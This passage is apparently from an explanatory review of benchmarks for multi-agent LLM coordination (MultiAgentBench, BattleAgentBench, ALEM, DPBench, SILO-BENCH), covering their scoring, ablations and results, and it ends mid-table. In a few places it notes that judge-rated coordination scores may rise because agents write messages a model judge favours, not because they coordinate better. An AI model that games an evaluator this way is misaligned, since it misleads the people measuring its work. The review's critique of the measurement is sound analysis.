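Zhu and colleagues compared the judge's ratings with people's only in Werewolf. Six annotators rated communication and planning in 60 tasks, with two annotators per task and the same instructions and inputs as the judge. The paper's text gives the largest difference in communication ratings as 0.38 points on the five-point scale, but its table shows a gap of 0.61 for GPT-4o-mini, which people rated 3.61 and the judge rated 3.00. Calculated from the five models' averages, the correlation between people and the judge is 0.72 for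 communication and 0.81 for planning. These correlations are mildly encouraging, but they rest on five data points from the scenario where coordination and task scores already agreed best. They don't show whether people would have given Llama-3.1-70B's Minecraft team a 75.

### How researchers have used it since

*Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues, April 2026) used the benchmark to test a way of improving teamwork. After each iteration, every agent reviews what its partners planned, did and said, then rates them from 1 to 7 on eight traits. Four traits concern warmth, such as trustworthiness, and four concern competence, such as reliability. The agent also writes down its evidence, and the resulting profiles become part of its input for the next step.

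They first tested this in simple two-player games against scripted opponents whose traits they had set. In the stag hunt, where a risky choice gives the highest payoff but only if both players make it, agents with profiles ended 15% away from the best possible payoff, compared with 65% for agents without them.

Abdurahman and colleagues ran four MultiAgentBench scenarios 100 times each with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B. They report task gains of 3–29% over baseline agents that already reasoned step by step. The largest gain was in Werewolf, where Qwen3-8B's score rose from 43.3 to 55.8. There is also good evidence that the agents used the profiles, because players rated as more malicious were more likely to be voted out afterwards.

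The coordination scores are harder to interpret. In coding with the graph structure, profiles raised Qwen3-8B's coordination score from 74.3 to 86.5, while its task score fell from 57.4 to 56.8. GPT-4o-mini gained 16.5 points in coordination but only 2.1 on the task. These results don't show whether agents that write about their partners' strengths coordinate better or simply produce messages and plans that a judge prefers. In bargaining, GPT-4o-mini's coordination score fell from 77.5 to 70.1, although Abdurahman and colleagues say coordination improved in all settings.

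Extra computation may also explain some of the gains, since profiles nearly doubled token use in the scenarios with the most communication. But the method also helped in Werewolf and in coding with agents organized in a tree, where the format limits how much agents can do and write. Abdurahman and colleagues left out the database scenario because it overlapped with coding, and Minecraft because it was hard to instrument. Those are the two scenarios that compare the team's work with a known correct answer.

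Their baselines also differ from the 2025 results. GPT-4o-mini scored 57.2 in bargaining instead of 74.5, and 25.3 in Werewolf instead of 14.1. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found even larger shifts after moving four of the scenarios into a harness shared with other benchmarks. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 80.8 to 33.3 in research and from 72.1 to 38.4 in bargaining, but rose from 53 to 57 in the database scenario. The judge was Gemini-3-Flash, so stricter judging may account for part of the drop. Scores in the research scenario also depend on the state of the web. GPT-4o-mini scored 30.6 with live access and 68.3 with saved copies of the pages.

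Newer models score close to the maximum in some scenarios. In the shared harness, GPT-5-mini reached 99.3 on the database task, and four newer models scored between 81 and 90 in research. The four scored only between 28 and 51 in coding. Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024, scored higher than all of them in coding, at 52.1, so the coding score probably depends on something besides the ability to write code.

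In *MASEval*, Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues (2026) ran three models in each of three agent frameworks. Every combination completed at least 92% of the research tasks, and bargaining scores ranged from 76 to 94. In research, changing the framework moved the completion rate by 5.6 points on average, while changing the model moved it by 3.8. The developers write on MASEval's *MultiAgentBench* documentation page that they use a version of MARBLE with bugs fixed, have not yet validated its results against the original, and have not tested Minecraft. Their software computes a communication score only if the agents' messages are logged in a particular format. MARBLE's own agents do this automatically, but other agents need extra code. Both sets of reruns report only task results for MultiAgentBench, so they show that newer models complete more of its tasks but not whether their coordination scores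 have improved.

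## What does BattleAgentBench measure?

*BattleAgentBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the tank game *Battle City* to test each model alone, then with teammates and rivals. It then repeats the hardest stages with messages switched off. The solo tests are meant to show what each agent can do alone, because a team's results are hard to interpret without that information. For example, in MultiAgentBench, which appeared seven months later, Llama-3.1-70B's Minecraft team earned high marks for teamwork but could place almost no blocks.

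### Seven stages

The game takes place on a square map 512 units wide. Tanks and bases are 32 units across, and walls block the way until a tank shoots through them. On each turn, an agent moves in one of four directions or shoots straight ahead.

| Level | Stage | Agents | Goal | Whom an agent can message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | One | Reach a base | Nobody |
| 1 | 2 | One | Reach a base among hostile tanks | Nobody |
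| 2 | 3 | Two teammates | Destroy the enemy base and protect their own | Its teammate |
| 2 | 4 | Two rivals | Destroy the rival's base and protect their own | Nobody |
| 3 | 5 | Two teams of two | Destroy the other team's base and protect their own | Its teammate |
| 3 | 6 | Four rivals | Defeat the other three | Rivals, to form temporary alliances |
| 3 | 7 | Several teams of two | Defeat all the other teams | Its teammate and rivals |

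Every stage after the first also has ten tanks that move and shoot at random. The first two stages last 60 turns and the others last 80. Wang, Zhang and colleagues chose these limits partly because calls to the models cost money. They describe stage 7 as having eight agents in four teams, but their list of settings shows six agents in three teams.

The single-agent stages come first because a model that does badly in a battle may be bad at cooperating or may be unable to steer. Llama-3-8B, for example, finished both single-agent stages farther from the base than it started, on average, so its low battle scores are weak evidence of poor teamwork.

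Comparing these stages can't replace a solo baseline. Stage 3 adds a second agent, but it also changes the scoring and the task, from reaching a base to attacking one and defending another. Nobody ran stage 3 with one tank, which would have shown what the second tank added. The closest comparison is stage 4, where a single tank has the same goal but also faces a rival agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 5.3 with two tanks in stage 3 and 4.3 with one tank in stage 4. These figures assume that the published columns are in order, since their headings call these stages 4 and 5. The rival also gives the single tank an extra target, so this comparison can't isolate the value of a teammate.

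Teammates are also fairly independent. Tanks can block each other, and two tanks can destroy an enemy agent faster than one because enemy agents take five hits to destroy. But a single tank can do everything the game requires, unlike either cook in Forced Coordination.

### What the agents see

In stage 5, the harness gives each agent the position, direction and health of its own tank, its teammate and its enemies, along with the positions of both bases. It also lists the team's latest targets and past joint attacks. Only the description of the walls is limited to the area around the tank. In an example from stage 7, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's tank was at (64, 32), and the model had the position of an enemy at (384, 0), more than half the map's width away.

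Agents therefore face only a weak form of partial observability, in which they don't see distant walls or know what the others plan to do. Wang, Zhang and colleagues list partial observation among the features they hoped to add later. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) groups BattleAgentBench with benchmarks that have symmetric information or short horizons.

An agent therefore doesn't need to tell its teammate where an enemy is, but it can still propose a target or ask for help. In the stage 7 example, Claude asked its teammate to switch to the distant tank because it posed the greatest threat to their base. This shows that the model could propose a joint plan. The example includes only Claude's side of the exchange, so it's unclear whether the teammate followed the plan.

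### Distance, accuracy and hits

In the first two stages, the main metric is forward distance, or how much closer the agent gets to the base:

forward distance = d(start, base) − d(end, base),

where d adds the horizontal and vertical distances. Claude 3.5 Sonnet covered 79% of the distance on average, GPT-4o-mini 70% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 50%. The best of the seven small open models covered 36%.

Two other metrics help explain poor results. Format accuracy is the share of turns in which the model's output follows the required format. Movement accuracy is the share of those correctly formatted turns in which the tank moves in the right direction. Random play scores about 0.5 on movement accuracy, since usually two of the four directions lead towards the target. High movement accuracy doesn't guarantee a high score. In stage 7, GLM-4-flash had a movement accuracy of 0.91, almost the same as Claude's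 0.92, but it scored only 0.3 points, while Claude scored 8.3.

From stage 3 on, the tested team earns 1 point for each hit on a tank and 5 for each hit on a base. It loses no points when enemies hit its own base, although protecting that base is part of the goal. If one tank attacks while the other guards the base, the team may coordinate well and still score less than two tanks that both attack. The score also doesn't require teamwork, since one agent could collect 10 points by hunting the ten random tanks, more than any model averaged in any stage.

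Forward distance is only a limited guide to the battle scores. Across the 11 models, the rank correlation between average results in level 1 and level 3 is 0.55. Claude and GPT-4o-mini lead at both levels, and the correlation falls to 0.18 without them. Some of the weaker models may have been better at fighting than at steering, but most of their scores were so low that a few lucky hits could change their ranking.

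### The same weak opponent every time

Wang, Zhang and colleagues had one model, Yi-1.5-9B, control every agent outside the tested team. This makes comparisons fairer, because no model gets a lower score just for facing a stronger opponent. But Yi-1.5-9B played poorly in the single-agent stages, where it covered only about 10% of the distance to the base and did little better than random movement. The battle scores therefore measure how well models exploit a weak opponent, and a stronger one might have changed the models' ranking.

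The choice matters even more where agents can form alliances, as in stage 6. There, the tested model controls one tank, and Yi-1.5-9B controls all three of its possible allies. A capable model may propose a sensible alliance and fail because its partner can't carry it out. The stage therefore doesn't measure how well two strong models would cooperate, and only Yi-1.5-9B had partners as capable as itself.

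### What happened without messages

In the communication ablation, the researchers reran level 3 with the same teams but no messages between any agents. Each cell below gives the score with messages, then the score without them.

| Model | Stage 5 | Stage 6 | Stage 7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.3 → 4.3 | 7.0 → 3.3 | 8.3 → 7.0 | 7.2 → 4.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.7 → 4.3 | 4.7 → 3.0 | 2.0 → 4.0 | 4.1 → 3.8 |
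| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.0 → 1.3 | 1.3 → 2.3 | 2.3 → 2.7 | 1.6 → 2.1 |
| GLM-4-flash | 0.7 → 1.0 | 2.0 → 2.0 | 0.3 → 6.0 | 1.0 → 3.0 |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 0.6 → 0.6 | 2.2 → 3.0 | 3.2 → 3.8 | 2.0 → 2.5 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 1.0 → 1.8 | 1.8 → 1.6 | 2.2 → 5.6 | 1.7 → 3.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.8 → 2.0 | 0.6 → 2.0 | 1.8 → 4.0 | 1.4 → 2.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.0 → 0.0 | 0.8 → 1.2 | 1.2 → 0.8 | 1.0 → 0.7 |
| GLM-4-9B | 1.0 → 0.6 | 0.6 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 6.0 | 0.9 → 2.5 |
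| Qwen2-7B | 0.0 → 0.0 | 1.4 → 1.0 | 1.2 → 3.6 | 0.9 → 1.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.2 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.2 | 0.2 → 2.3 | 0.1 → 0.8 |

Wang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that only Claude and GPT-4o-mini cooperated effectively, and that cooperation either didn't help or hurt the other models. They write that only these two models scored lower without messages, but Llama-3-8B's average also fell by 0.3 points, the same drop as GPT-4o-mini's.

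The evidence is strongest for Claude, the only model whose score fell in all three stages without messages. It is much weaker for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers ran each stage three times for the four models they accessed through an API and five times for the open models. GPT-4o-mini's total across its nine runs was about 37 points with messages and 34 without, a difference smaller than the value of one hit on a base, and its score in stage 7 doubled without messages.

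Eight of the 11 models improved without messages. If messages made no difference and each model were equally likely to go up or down, the chance of at least eight improving would be about 11%. About 84% of the eight models' combined improvement came from stage 7, where GLM-4-flash went from 0.3 to 6.0 and GLM-4-9B from 1.0 to 6.0. The published descriptions of stage 7 differ on the number of agents, so the two sets of runs may have used different versions of the stage. That would explain why so many unrelated models improved there, though nothing in the paper confirms it.

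Removing messages also changes more than communication within the team. It simplifies the required output, because the agents no longer have to write a cooperation command each turn. Without messages, five of the eight models that improved followed the format more often in every stage, so they probably wasted fewer turns. This can't explain Mistral-7B's improvement, because its format accuracy roughly halved. The opponents lost their messages too, and Yi-1.5-9B was one of the models that scored higher without them. A cleaner test would have let the tested agents keep writing messages but not delivered them, and would have left their opponents' messages alone.

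*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* later reported a clearer effect. In its ablation, removing messages lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's coordination score from 17.5 to 5.3.

### Newer battle games

Newer models have long since overtaken all 11 that Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested. The project's code page, THUDM's *BattleAgentBench*, offered scripts for new runs but had no leaderboard in December 2024, and a later version of the paper kept the 2024 results. Those scores are now mainly of historical interest. The design is still useful because the early stages can show when a model is too weak at the base task for its battle score to be a good measure of teamwork, and because the ablation tested whether messages helped.

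O'Neill and colleagues tested temporary alliances with newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each tries to be the first to control two secretly assigned regions. They see only the territories they hold or border, so information is worth trading, and they can break any deal they make. Barring the tested agent from negotiating cut its win rate from 22.2% to 12.3% across 162 starting positions. Its rivals could still negotiate, so the drop measures the disadvantage of being the only player who can't. BattleAgentBench stopped all agents from communicating, so its test doesn't measure that disadvantage.

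Large team battles remained difficult for agents in *RTSGameBench* (2026). No agent won more than 20% of its games in uneven team battles or free-for-alls, while people using the same interface won at least 70%. The human results show that the tasks are feasible, a comparison BattleAgentBench lacks.

*MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026) measures teamwork more directly by counting kills to which at least two teammates contributed. Against four opponents trained by reinforcement learning, a language-model team averaged 0.0 shared kills per game, while its opponents averaged between 7.5 and 9.5. But the model chose not to attack in 94.7% of its valid replies in games against the benchmark's main set of opponents. Teammates who rarely attack have few chances to share kills, so the gap may come from poor skill at the base task rather than poor teamwork. Testing the same model alone against a simple target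 would help distinguish the two.

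## How can a benchmark vary how tightly agents depend on one another?

The stages of BattleAgentBench differ in several ways at once. A cleaner design would change only how much the agents depend on each other. ALEM, the environment behind *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (June 2026, revised in November), comes close. Its designers list one earlier environment with adjustable coordination difficulty, HECOGrid, but class it as short.

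In ALEM, a forager, a miner and a warrior explore a world of nine levels, where they gather resources, craft tools and fight monsters. A run lasts up to 10,000 steps and ends early if all three die. ALEM extends Craftax-Coop, a game introduced in *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) in which agents have different roles and trade with one another. It adds marked tasks that require several agents, and a single number, α, sets how hard these tasks are to carry out.

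### From supply chains to simultaneous moves

ALEM orders dependencies by the time between two linked actions. The gap is longest for supply, where one agent provides a tool or resource that may matter to another much later. It is a few steps for a handover, where one agent starts a job and another must finish it before a deadline. A synchronous task has no gap, because every agent it requires must act on the same target in the same step.

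Making a diamond pickaxe can involve all of these. The agents need a wood pickaxe to mine stone, a stone pickaxe to mine iron and an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds. They also need a special forge, which takes 10 stone, 3 iron and 2 coal to build, and the building site may require either a handover or a joint action. Finally, two agents must stand at the forge and craft the pickaxe in the same step. Agents can send each other resources at any distance, and a request stays open for ten turns, so trading needs much less precise timing than crafting.

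Older environments mostly cover one part of this range: simultaneous action in SMAC, handovers in Overcooked and long-range effects in some Melting Pot scenarios.

Separately from the time gap, ALEM varies coupling by making some synchronous tasks hard and others soft. A lone agent always fails at a hard task. It can succeed at a soft one, but the team gets a bonus if enough agents act together.

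The game draws a new map and new joint tasks for every episode, so a team can't memorise where to meet or how many agents a particular tree needs. About a quarter of resource blocks, such as trees and ores, get a joint task. A quarter of these tasks are handovers, and the rest are synchronous, split evenly between hard and soft. Some monsters and building sites also require several agents. Random placement can put a task where too few agents fit around it. The designers wrote a scripted policy with full knowledge of the map to probe how much of the maximum score is attainable, and it skips such tasks.

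Roles add another kind of dependence, which the designers call soft specialisation. For example, the miner always succeeds at making a pickaxe, while the forager and the warrior succeed with probability 1 − α.

### What the difficulty setting changes

| What α changes | Easy (α = 0.3) | Medium (α = 0.6) | Hard (α = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for finishing a handover | 9–17 steps | 5–10 steps | 3–6 steps |
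| Chance that a lone agent fails at a soft task | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Chance that a non-specialist succeeds | 70% | 40% | 10% |

The number of opportunities to coordinate is the same at every difficulty. Each difficulty has the same share of joint tasks, the same mix of hard and soft ones, and 12 building sites. Monsters' health and the agents' starting resources also stay fixed unless a researcher scales them.

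For soft tasks and roles, α controls coupling. A lone agent needs 1/(1 − α) attempts on average, which is 1.4 on Easy and 10 on Hard. Agents could do each other's jobs and finish soft tasks alone without penalty at α = 0, and would depend on each other completely at α = 1. For handovers, however, α mainly shortens the time gap. If a team does worse on Hard, its score alone doesn't show whether it missed deadlines or relied too much on agents working outside their roles. Changing one row of the table at a time would separate these explanations.

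Soft specialisation is also weaker than the 10% success rate suggests, because an agent can often try again. On Hard, a non-specialist has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts. For agents trained in the game, only 38% of role-restricted achievements matched the agent's own role, close to the third expected if all three agents did everything. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figure was 52%. The trained agents were among the best at coordinating, so dividing work by role doesn't seem to have been essential.

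Adding agents is another way to raise the difficulty. In *CoCoBench* (2026), a test of planning for teams of simulated robots, average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 45.8% with three and 43.1% with four. But an extra agent can also make mistakes unrelated to teamwork, a problem α avoids by keeping the team at three.

### How the scores work

ALEM has 93 achievements, and the team gets the points for each one the first time any agent unlocks it in an episode. By their names, 27 of the achievements involve coordination. These are worth 159 points, and the others, such as collecting wood or defeating a zombie, are worth 217. Three percentages follow:

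- Base% = base points / 217
- Coord.% = coordination points / 159
- Total% = all points / 376

Base% and Coord.% don't add up to Total% because each has its own maximum. Instead,

Total% = (217 × Base% + 159 × Coord.%) / 376 ≈ 0.58 × Base% + 0.42 × Coord.%.

On Hard, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a Base% of 13.8 and a Coord.% of 17.5, which gives a Total% of about 15.4.

Fixed game rules award these points, so a team can't raise its score just by writing messages that a model judge likes, as it could in MultiAgentBench. But Coord.% counts each achievement only once, so it measures variety more than reliability. A team that fails at a handover 50 times and then succeeds gets the same credit as one that succeeds every time.

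Coord.% also depends partly on base-task skill. Agents can't jointly mine diamonds before somebody has made an iron pickaxe, so a team that is bad at crafting will miss many coordination points however well it cooperates.

### What 13 models achieved

The designers tested 13 language models without any training in the game. In the main tests, the same model controlled all three agents. The average score (Total%) was about 6%, or roughly 23 of the 376 points.

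| Reference point | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of 13 language models | About 6% Total |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro on Hard | 13.8% Base, 17.5% Coord. |
| GPT-5.4 on Hard | 11.8% Base, 4.2% Coord. |
| MARL agents after a billion training steps, on Hard | 17.6% Coord. |
| Human pilot | 22.1% Total |

GPT-5.4 is the clearest example of a model that does well on base tasks but coordinates less well. It had the second-highest Base% across difficulties, but its 4.2% Coord. on Hard amounts to only 6.7 points per episode, slightly more than the 5.9 points an average coordination achievement is worth. It made the most trades of any model, 48.9 per evaluation compared with Gemini's 29.3, but revived fallen teammates about half as often as Gemini. Since trades work at any distance and allow ten turns for a response, GPT-5.4 may have handled loosely timed dependencies better than tightly timed ones.

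Gemma-4-26B, a much smaller open model, showed the opposite pattern, with a higher Coord.% than Base%. It also clearly beat GPT-5.4's Coord.% on Hard, even though the harness could parse only about 62% of its actions. The two scores therefore measure partly different things. GPT-5.4's low Coord.% doesn't prove that it can't coordinate, because the prompt tells agents to unlock as many achievements as possible, and a model may prioritize those it can get alone as a better use of its time.

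Gemini and the trained agents had almost the same Coord.% on Hard, but only Gemini earned any points for joint construction, where the agents have to gather materials, meet at a site and build together. It collected 7% of the points available for this. A long sequence of actions that is rewarded only at the end is hard to discover by trial and error, whereas Gemini had the recipe in its prompt.

The trained agents aren't an upper limit either. alem-world's *Alem RL Baselines* contains 120 saved training results, covering four learning methods at three difficulties and two training lengths, with five runs of each combination. When the designers extended the best method's training on Hard to three billion steps, its coordination score was still rising at the end.

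The human result is only a rough guide to how well people usually do, because it comes from one team of three designers who already knew the game. They shared a keyboard and could talk throughout. They played one session on Easy and one on Hard, both in the world used for the models' first episode. On Easy, the team died after 478 steps. On Hard, it stopped after 455 steps with everyone alive, so its score could only have risen if it had continued. Gemini's runs on Hard averaged about 1,140 steps, judging by the number of logged actions, so the human team seems to have made faster progress per step.

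These results come from one game, and all the language models played through text. The designers tested no Claude models. They released a public leaderboard, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro date from early 2026, so the paper's results don't show how the newest models would do.

### Why most models score the same on Easy and Hard

The 13 models' average Total% stayed near 6 at every difficulty. Most models rarely got past the basic achievements on any setting, so α mainly affected tasks they would have failed anyway. For example, a team that can't finish a handover within 17 steps will also fail if the deadline is shortened to 6. The steady average therefore doesn't show that the models coped well with harder coordination.

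Results from stronger teams support this explanation. The agents trained for a billion steps did worse as α rose, and both they and Gemini unlocked fewer intermediate and advanced achievements on harder settings. The difficulty setting therefore works, but only for teams that score well enough on easier settings for their scores to fall. Testing the other models on a range of easier settings below α = 0.3 might show where they begin to fail.

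Individual models' scores also changed in ways the average doesn't show. GPT-5.4's Base% was 14.1 on Easy, 10.0 on Medium and 11.8 on Hard, and its Coord.% was 7.0, 4.0 and 4.2. Its Total% therefore fell from about 11.1 on Easy to 7.5 on Medium, then rose to 8.6 on Hard. There is no obvious reason why Hard should be easier than Medium, and the rise may be chance, since closed models played only ten episodes at each difficulty.

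Language models did comparatively well on handovers, where the second agent has some time to arrive. They did much worse on hard synchronous tasks, where Gemini earned 18% of the available points and the next-best models earned 9%. In these tasks, agents must choose the same target, stand on different sides of it, face it and act together, and the attempt fails if they make a mistake at any stage.

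### What messages, memory and instructions contribute

The designers repeated the Hard tests with parts of the harness removed, using Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma-4-31B, the strongest closed and open models. They could switch off Gemma's reasoning but only reduce Gemini's. Each cell gives Base%, then Coord.%.

| Harness | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 13.8 / 17.5 | 7.3 / 8.8 |
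| No messages | 11.6 / 5.3 | 8.3 / 3.8 |
| No private notes | 13.6 / 13.1 | 8.6 / 8.6 |
| Less or no reasoning | 10.3 / 9.7 | 4.6 / 5.5 |
| No coordination rules or cues | Not tested | 10.1 / 0.7 |

Without messages, Gemini lost 70% of its coordination score and Gemma 57%, while their base scores changed much less. Agents could still see their teammates' positions and health, so the messages probably helped mainly by conveying plans and timing. In a sample of messages from all three difficulties, a model judge classified 41% of Gemini's and 31% of Gemma's as instructions to a specific teammate. About 36% of Gemini's messages and 22% of Gemma's dealt with timing. Agents rarely discussed their plans, though. In the Hard runs, fewer than 2% of either model's messages contained a question.

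The private notes helped Gemini but made almost no difference to Gemma. Agents see only their last eight turns, and the notes are their only way to store anything for longer. Gemini often used them as a schedule, such as finishing a handover on turn 9, moving on turn 10 and giving a teammate wood on turn 11. Its notes contained an ordered plan 69% of the time, compared with 33% for Gemma. Gemma more often wrote down its position and other facts that the next observation would show anyway. This difference in use plausibly explains why the notes helped only Gemini, but the evidence comes from two models, and nobody checked the model judge's labels for the notes against human ones.

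Reducing reasoning lowered both scores for both models, so reasoning seems to help with the game in general. Gemma partly made up for the loss by working through its moves in its notes, which grew by about half.

For Gemma, the instructions mattered even more than the messages. In the normal harness, agents receive an explanation of how joint actions work and cues about each visible task. For example, an agent may be told that cutting down a tree takes three agents at once, and which side of the tree it is on. When the designers removed these rules and cues but kept the guide to the rest of the game, Coord.% fell from 8.8 to 0.7. They describe ALEM as a test of whether agents can infer and carry out changing coordination requirements. Since the normal harness spells out the requirements, the usual scores mostly measure whether agents can carry them out.

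The same experiment complicates another result. With Gemma, the designers compared Base% in four versions of the game:

- 12.8 with one agent
- 11.4 with three agents but no roles or joint tasks
- 10.1 with roles added
- 7.3 in the complete game on Hard

They conclude that working with others adds difficulty beyond the base game. But Gemma also scored 10.1 in the complete Hard game when nobody told it about the joint tasks. The last drop, from 10.1 to 7.3, may therefore come from agents spending time on joint tasks that they could have spent on base achievements. The confidence intervals overlap, so this is only a possibility. Still, a team can lower its Base% by trying to coordinate, even if its members are just as skilled. The trade was worthwhile here, since Total% rose from 6.1 to about 7.9.

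Random variation between identical runs also affects what such comparisons can show. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) compared ways of connecting agents on a customer-service benchmark. Even when the set-ups gave the model equivalent inputs, the differences between their scores ranged from −3 to +18 percentage points across two random seeds. ALEM has different tasks and scores, so this range doesn't carry over directly. The effect of messages is unlikely to be due to chance, because it is large and appears in both models, but Gemini's 4.4-point loss without notes is less certain.

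### Teams made of different models

The revised paper reports tests of six teams that combined different models. These mixed teams made more base progress than single-model teams, but their Coord.% was 3.3 points lower on average.

This change may not show up in Total%. A 3.3-point drop in Coord.% lowers Total% by 1.4 points, and a 2.4-point gain in Base% offsets that. The first version of the paper compared two mixed teams mainly by Total%, and both scored within 0.1 points of the average for their members' single-model teams. One combined Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Gemma-4-31B, but including the strongest model didn't raise the team to that model's level.

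The scoring rules may partly explain why the two scores moved in opposite directions. A base achievement counts as soon as any agent unlocks it, so models with different strengths can make up for one another's weaknesses without working together. This resembles the gain from making several independent attempts. Joint tasks don't have this benefit, because one agent going to the wrong tree can make the whole attempt fail.

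Different models may also have different habits. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), agents playing simple coordination games often failed to agree on a convention, and they tended to describe their own choice as the only natural one. In ALEM, Gemini sends more instructions and plans, while Gemma sends more status reports, so each may expect something from teammates that the other doesn't provide. Agents in ALEM can discuss such differences, but they rarely ask each other questions. Giving mixed teams a shared message format, or time to agree on one, would help show whether mismatched habits cause the loss.

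## What happens when agents see different things or must act at the same moment?

Mismatched habits may have hurt the mixed teams in ALEM, but agents can also fail because they reason too similarly. This failure is hard to identify in such a complex game. Several smaller benchmarks from 2026 each isolate one difficulty, such as acting at the same time as the other agents or having only part of the data.

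### Five philosophers and five forks

DPBench uses the dining philosophers problem, which Edsger Dijkstra posed in 1965. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat and puts them down afterwards. On each of 30 steps, an agent can take its left fork, take its right fork, release what it holds or wait. It sees its two forks and its own meals, but not the rest of the table.

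If all five agents run the same model and act simultaneously, they can block one another on the first move:

1. Every fork is free, so all five agents receive the same description of the situation.
2. Each agent concludes that it should take its left fork first.
3. The five left forks are five different forks, so every attempt succeeds.
4. Each agent now holds one fork and needs another that its neighbour holds.
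5. If they all wait, nobody ever eats. If they all release, they return to the starting position and can repeat the mistake.

This is a deadlock. Each agent's choice was reasonable given what it could see, but the choices failed in combination. ALEM's synchronous tasks reward agents for doing the same thing in the same step, but here doing so causes the failure. Agents that choose at random among left, right and wait rarely deadlock this way on the first move, because the chance that all five go left or all five go right is 2 × (1/3)⁵, or less than 1%.

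Taking turns lets agents react to one another, which gives them a chance to avoid deadlock but doesn't guarantee that they will. Suppose the philosophers move one at a time around the table, and the first four each take their left fork. By the time the fifth moves, it can see that a neighbour already holds one of its forks. If it waits, the neighbour on its other side can pick up the last free fork and eat. If it takes its left fork anyway, the table deadlocks just as before.

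Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested five models and a baseline that picks its moves at random:

| Agents | Deadlock rate, simultaneous | Meals per step, simultaneous | Deadlock rate, taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0.45 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 0.46 | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 0.44 | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.27 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0.15 | 0% |
| Random moves | 13% | 0.30 | 0% |

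The first version of the paper headlined deadlock rates above 95%. In the second version, which these figures come from, rates under the default instructions range from 25% to 90%. The only rate above 95% is for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which deadlocked in all 20 runs when the instructions gave no goal. Four of the models deadlocked clearly more often than random agents did, but GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 5 of 20 runs and the random agents in 4 of 30, which is too close to tell them apart.

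DPBench's deadlock rate, meals per step and fairness score are each of little use without the others. The deadlock rate records whether a group got stuck, but not how much it achieved first. Claude Opus 4.5 deadlocked about four times as often as the random agents, yet its groups ate 50% more meals per step. The fairness score is based on how evenly the philosophers eat, so it reaches its maximum of 1.00 in the runs where Gemini's philosophers ate nothing.

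Claude's 60% deadlock rate with turn-taking reflects a different kind of failure. Its agents spent about 36% of their moves waiting, compared with 11% for Gemini's, and many runs timed out without any agent holding two forks. Hasan and BusiReddyGari count these runs as deadlocks too, although the agents weren't blocking one another in a circle. The low meal counts suggest that only one philosopher moved per step with turn-taking, so a run had 30 moves instead of 150 and fewer chances to go wrong.

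### What ends the deadlock

To find out what helps, Hasan and BusiReddyGari changed one thing at a time for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most.

| Change | Deadlock rate |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| Memory of the last three or five steps | 85–90% |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% |
| Instruction to predict what neighbours will do | 5% |
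| Instruction to sometimes wait before taking a fork | 0% |
| Rule that gives odd and even seats different first forks | 0% |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10% |

One round of messages fails for much the same reason as simultaneous moves do. All five agents announce their plans at once, so they can all announce similar plans. With three rounds, agents can read one another's plans and change their own, but this takes four to five times as many model calls, and agents did what they had said they would do only 76% of the time.

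The rule about seats requires nothing extra. Even-numbered philosophers reach for the right fork first and odd-numbered ones for the left, so some neighbours reach for the same fork, and the one that loses holds nothing while it waits. The philosophers therefore can't all hold exactly one fork at once. But an agent given this rule only has to follow an instruction, not work out how to coordinate. Gemini's deadlock rate was 0% with the rule and 90% without it, which suggests that it can carry out a protocol but usually doesn't find one unprompted. The default instructions name the dining philosophers problem and warn about deadlock, and the model's training data probably included the textbook solution.

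The 10% deadlock rate for ten philosophers is odd if agents really reason identically, since ten agents that all take the left fork block one another just as five do. As a rough calculation, if a group of five is equally likely to deadlock on each of 30 steps, a 90% rate over the run implies about 7% per step. If each agent falls into the pattern independently, a group of ten has a chance of about 0.5% per step, or 15% over the run, which is close to the observed rate. (For Llama 4 Maverick, the same calculation gives just under 7%, and the observed rate was 17%.) Many of the deadlocks may therefore have come from agents that reasoned similarly but not identically and had many chances to block one another.

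All these tests used one model from 2025, with 20 or 30 runs per condition. They show that the rules around a model can matter more than the differences between models, but they don't show that the same fixes would help every model equally.

### When each agent holds a fragment of the data

At the start of DPBench, every agent sees the same thing. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, tested the reverse. They split the input of 30 algorithmic tasks into equal fragments and gave one to each agent. The tasks have three levels, according to who needs to hear from whom:

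- In aggregation tasks, such as finding the largest number, each agent can reduce its fragment to one value and send it to a collector.
- In neighbour tasks, such as computing running totals, each agent mainly needs a result from the agents next to it.
- In global tasks, such as sorting, any agent's answer may depend on any other agent's data.

Teams of 2 to 100 agents had up to 100 rounds to communicate, and messages from one round arrived in the next. The success rate is the share of agents that submit the correct answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 36.9%, GPT-OSS-120B 16.9% and Qwen3-Next-80B 8.2%. DeepSeek's results show how both team size and task type matter:

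| Task level | 2 agents | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
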